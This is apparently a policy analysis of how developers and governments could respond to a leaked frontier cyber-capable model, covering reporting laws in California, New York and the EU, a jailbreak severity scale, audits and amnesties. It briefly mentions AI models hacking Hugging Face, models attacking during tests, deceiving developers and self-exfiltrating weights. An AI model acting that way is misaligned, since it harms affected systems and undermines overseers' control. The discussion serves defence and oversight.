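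Export law fits model weights better than it fits remote access. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself, and sending them abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. A licence requirement could stop an American company from storing weights in a foreign data centre and help prosecutors punish an employee who sent them overseas. It might prevent some thefts by limiting who handles the weights. But if it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from them, as Rozenshtein warns, it could exclude some of the people needed to fix the model.

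Export controls cannot retrieve a copy of a model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that American export rules have not restricted open-weight models because nobody can practically contain them once they are published. The same is true of stolen weights that someone posts online, whatever their legal status. Lutnick also could not have ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw its model. Anyone with enough computing power could still run Kimi K2.7 throughout the shutdown, even though it had reproduced the results that led to the shutdown.

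## What a response to a leaked model could consist of

Because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy, a response to a leak has to start from what has leaked.

| What has leaked | First steps | Whom to warn | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface access | Close the route, save the logs, establish what the intruders asked for | Maintainers of software whose flaws the model described | Answers the intruders saved |
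| Weights | Stop any copying still under way, ask hosting sites and computing companies to refuse copies, involve the police | Everyone who defends software the model could attack | Private copies |
| An ability that others now have | Fix software faster, give defenders equally good models | Everyone, preferably before the ability spreads | The ability itself |

### When intruders had interface access

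The developer should save the logs while it closes the route, because automatic deletion may otherwise destroy the intruders' earliest conversations. It should then look for other accounts that used the same route.

Investigators may want to leave an intruder connected long enough to identify them. This is hard to justify when the model can write a working exploit overnight. While it traces the connection, the developer could instead send the intruder's requests to a weaker model, although an attentive intruder might notice the difference.

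The developer can use the logs to decide whom to warn. Suppose they show that the model described 30 unknown flaws to the intruders and wrote working exploits for five of them. The developer should first warn the maintainers of the software with those five flaws, and preferably send a proposed fix, because many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. A patch can't help with every kind of request. The route in April also lacked the classifiers for biological weapons, and if the logs had shown a serious attempt to get that kind of help, Anthropic's best option would have been to tell the authorities which people had asked and what they had learned.

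Logs may be incomplete, particularly in a vendor's environment. The developer then depends on any records the intruders kept, so it has a reason to persuade them to hand those records over.

### When somebody has copied the weights

Copying a large model can take a long time, so the developer first has to find out whether the theft has finished. If copying the model would take 200 days and the developer noticed on day 60, the thief would have 30% of the file, which is probably of little use.

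If the thief has the whole file, the developer should announce the theft and describe what the model can do, without saying where to find a copy. The announcement may lead some people to look for one, but defenders need to know about the danger to prepare for it.

Hosting sites can compare uploads with a digital fingerprint of the stolen file. This catches exact copies, but rounding the model's weights or changing the file's format produces a different fingerprint, so the sites would also need to compare the weights themselves. Cloud companies could ask more questions of new customers who rent enough chips to run the model. But these companies usually avoid inspecting what their customers do, and a state with its own chips does not need to rent any. These measures would mainly slow the spread among hobbyists.

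Prosecutors can charge a thief who lives in a country that cooperates, and a defendant might reveal who else received the model. But a trial takes months or years, and other holders can use their copies in the meantime. Patching software faster would do more to limit the damage, and the developer could help pay for it. The developer should also quickly offer the model to many more defenders, since the theft removes much of the reason for denying them access.

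### When others have the same ability

When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, there was no account to close or thief to charge, so the only possible response was defence. Organisations can install updates within hours instead of weeks, keep copies of their data offline, and divide their networks so that one compromised computer does not expose the rest. Governments can pay people to check reports of flaws and write fixes.

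The same work reduces the harm from both stolen weights and leaked interface access, so it is the safest investment for a government that doesn't know which kind of leak will come next.

### What developers must report in America

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer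 in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The April access met none of these conditions. The group used Mythos Preview through an interface, and nobody has reported an injury. Read literally, the law would not have required a report until somebody was hurt, even if the group had stolen the weights. The 24-hour rule would not have required one sooner, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

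The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight, so a billion-dollar attack in which a criminal closely directed a stolen model might fall outside the definition too.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but a model trained with fewer may be very good at hacking. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change that definition.

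New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's text has the same trigger for weights, including the requirement that somebody die or be injured. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the shorter deadline and the fines won't apply to a leak that the law doesn't count as an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

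### What developers must report in Europe

The European Union's rules come closer to covering a leak. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it does to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. No one has reported such harm from the April access.

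A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic said in 2025 it would sign, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" if their model's involvement led to it. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

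A signatory would therefore have to report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt. It could try to dispute this, because the Act's definitions override the Code's, and the Act's definition requires harm.

The Code is less clear about access through an interface. It defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person reaching or moving weights or associated assets from secure storage, which the April group apparently did not do. But its wording allows for other kinds of breach, and the intrusion into a vendor's environment might be one. The April case also fits well with what the Code calls a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. However, signatories have to supply data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

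| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | April's interface access | Stolen weights, no known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay" | Probably not covered | Unclear |
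| EU Code of Practice | In use by signatories | Five days for a serious breach | Arguable | Covered |

Anthropic seems to have learned of the intrusion by 21 April. If the Code covered it, a first report was due by about 26 April. The company may have told governments privately, but it did not publish its account of the incident for another 115 days.

The Commission could not have punished a missed deadline at the time, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is also uncertain whether Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on the European market by April. More broadly, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to enforce the Act.

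### A better trigger for reports

State officials said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

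Legislators could require a report whenever an unapproved person uses a restricted model or obtains its weights, even if no harm is known. Limiting the rule to restricted models would keep the number of reports small. A developer with 5,000 users would file about five a year if each user had a 0.1% annual chance of causing a leak. A rule covering every model would overwhelm officials, since Anthropic reportedly banned 11.4 million accounts in six months.

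Developers may know very little in the first few days, and the European template sensibly allows for this. A signatory to the Code must record which information is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and can supply it later. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

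All of these reports go to governments. The California, New York and EU reporting rules do not require the developer to warn the maintainers of software whose flaws an intruder has learned about. A developer's own policy may require such warnings, but outsiders often can't tell. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in September that Anthropic had not fully explained its rules for telling affected parties and the government about incidents. He was asking about attacks by Anthropic's models during tests, but the same rules would matter after a leak.

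### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A reporting rule works better if developers and officials agree on how serious an incident is. They had no common measure in June, when Anthropic and the White House disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond tools that are already widely available?
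- Breadth: for how many different attacking tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can somebody else obtain the technique?

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right that much weaker models gave the same help. A technique that let any user build full Firefox exploits with one prompt would score high on at least capability gain and ease of weaponisation.

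For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

The 30 June draft does not explain how to combine the four scores. Developers would also be scoring weaknesses in their own products, and a government could reject the result, as one might well have done in June. Scores will also go out of date, because a jailbreak that gave users a rare ability in June gives them much less once they can download a model with the same ability.

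### How a similar scale could rank leaks

The scale below is an illustration, and no company or government uses it. It gives a leak from 0 to 3 points for each of four things:

- Gain: what the leaked model can do beyond anything the public can get
- Spread: how many people have it
- Permanence: how much of it the developer can't take back
- Misuse: what the intruders did with it, with 2 points if nobody knows yet

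The score is gain × (spread + permanence + misuse), with a maximum of 27. Multiplying by the gain makes the score zero if the leak gives nobody anything new.

| Leak of Mythos Preview | Gain | Spread | Permanence | Misuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The April access, on the day Anthropic learned of it | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| The April access, if full logs showed only simple websites | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
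| Weights taken by one unknown thief in April | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Weights posted online in April | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Weights posted online in December | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A law could use the scores to set deadlines for telling the government: 15 days for a score below 10, 72 hours for 10 to 17, and 24 hours with a public warning for 18 or more. Anthropic would have had to tell the government about the April access within three days. Reading the logs might have lowered the score to 3, so such a law would give developers a reason to keep good logs.

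The zero in the last row applies only to hacking, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up. Mythos Preview may still be ahead of open-weight models in biology, so the developer would have to score each ability separately and act on the highest result. The points also depend on judgement, and a developer has a motive to choose low ones, so an outside body would need to see the logs and be able to change the score.

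### Security standards for vendors

The April intruders got in through a vendor, so stricter rules for vendors are the most direct way to prevent a repeat. A developer could require its vendors by contract to keep full logs, use short-lived credentials and have separate permissions for restricted models. It could also keep its classifiers on unless a particular task requires turning them off.

Existing rules cover access to a model's weights more than access to the model through requests. The EU Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might reach unreleased weights, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure such weights. Neither provision covers a contractor who can send requests to a model but can't reach its weights.

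No developer appears to have published what better vendor security would cost. Background checks might be cheap. At an illustrative $50 each, they would cost $2.5 million for the roughly 50,000 people on the vendors' rating platforms, or $10,000 for 200 people cleared to use restricted models. Slower work would probably cost more, and small vendors that could not meet the rules might drop out.

Anthropic would also have learned little from a background check on a contractor with a clean record who liked to hunt for unreleased models. Letting fewer contractors use a restricted model would be cheaper than checking all of them, and would probably prevent more leaks.

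### Outside audits

A developer can write good rules for vendors but fail to follow them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check each leading developer as a whole, including its information security. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more confidential information and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. The paper concludes that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

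An audit at the second level might well have caught one of Anthropic's mistakes, because an auditor comparing the company's policy with its settings could have noticed that the biological classifiers were off for vendor traffic. An annual visit might have come too early or too late, which is why Brundage and colleagues also want continuous automated checks.

Auditors need specific commitments to check against, but the ones developers publish are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the commitments of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies wrote, and some may do more in practice. SB 53 allows fines for developers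 that break their own frameworks, which makes a vague framework safer for the company.

Brundage and colleagues concede that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise and that the number of auditors would have to grow quickly. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI developers and could gain from demand for audits. A company that pays its own auditor may also look for a lenient one. Auditors also add a small risk of a leak. If there were 20 of them, each with a 0.1% chance a year of causing one, together they would add about a 2% chance a year.

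### Admitting partners in stages

A developer could admit a few partners first and add more only after its controls have worked, but it would be hard to tell whether they had. With 1,000 users, even a developer that could detect every leak would find none in three months 78% of the time if each user had a 0.1% chance a year of causing one, and 98% of the time if the chance was 0.01%. Three months without a leak is therefore only weak evidence that users are careful.

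As a better test, the developer could hire people to misuse approved accounts in realistic ways and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 20 of 20 testers, their true detection rate would probably be above 86%, because monitors with an 86% rate would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time. The result would apply only to the kinds of intrusion the testers tried.

Staging also shortens the head start of defenders admitted later. If Anthropic had admitted four groups to Mythos Preview five weeks apart, starting on the day it announced the model, the last group would have had only five weeks to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights came out. It makes sense to admit the maintainers of the most widely used software first and companies that mainly want to improve a product last.

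### Letting users come forward

The people most likely to know about a leak are those taking part in it. Suppose ten people share a login and each has a 0.1% chance a day of reporting it. The chance that someone reports it within a week is 7%. If promising an amnesty raised each person's daily chance to 1%, the chance of a report within a week would be 51%. This assumes that the ten decide independently, but a larger group does give the developer more chances to hear of the leak.

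In July, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Someone who knows that a colleague is sharing a vendor's login would need a different channel, preferably one that accepts anonymous messages. California's whistleblower protections would not help most of these people. They cover employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, and a contractor who rates a model's answers is unlikely to qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

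Under an amnesty, the developer could promise not to sue anyone who reports a leak before the developer finds it, stops using the model and hands over what they saved. This would cost little beyond paying staff to read and check the reports. But the developer can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges, so it would need to agree a policy with them first. A contractor might also share access more freely if they expect to be forgiven for confessing. Permanently ending the access of any contractor who shares it, even if they report it promptly, would reduce that temptation. Rewards for reporting would increase it, so any payment should go only to people who barely used the model.

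### China, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Better controls at an American company don't stop foreign developers from publishing similar models. China's government may want to control those models too. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains why Beijing might hesitate. Chinese models are popular abroad because they are cheap and good enough for many jobs, and China could lose that market if it restricted new ones. On the other hand, attackers in the United States could download a powerful Chinese model and use it against China.

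Trivium China also noted that Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could use it. The talks did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August or Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November.

International agreements offer little so far. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. A leak might count as a serious incident, in which case Anthropic would have to warn the other signatories.

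Britain wants to negotiate a Manchester Compact during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists the disclosure of risks and incidents among the compact's subjects, and negotiators could decide to include leaks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than the Paris Call, but it is still only a proposal.

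### Who could coordinate across borders

No international body appears to have the job of responding to a leaked model. National cybersecurity agencies are probably best placed to spread warnings, because they already do this for ordinary software flaws. Government testers like Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI could establish what a leaked model can do. The European Commission's AI Office can pass on what it learns from reports under the Code.

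Trump's order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse in which federal agencies share information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. After a leak, the company could send the clearinghouse a list of the flaws that the model had described to intruders.

Sharing that list widely would be dangerous because it would help attackers about as much as maintainers. The details should go only to people who can write or check the fixes. Other governments, including China's, need to know which software to update and how urgently, and a coordinator can tell them once the fix is ready.
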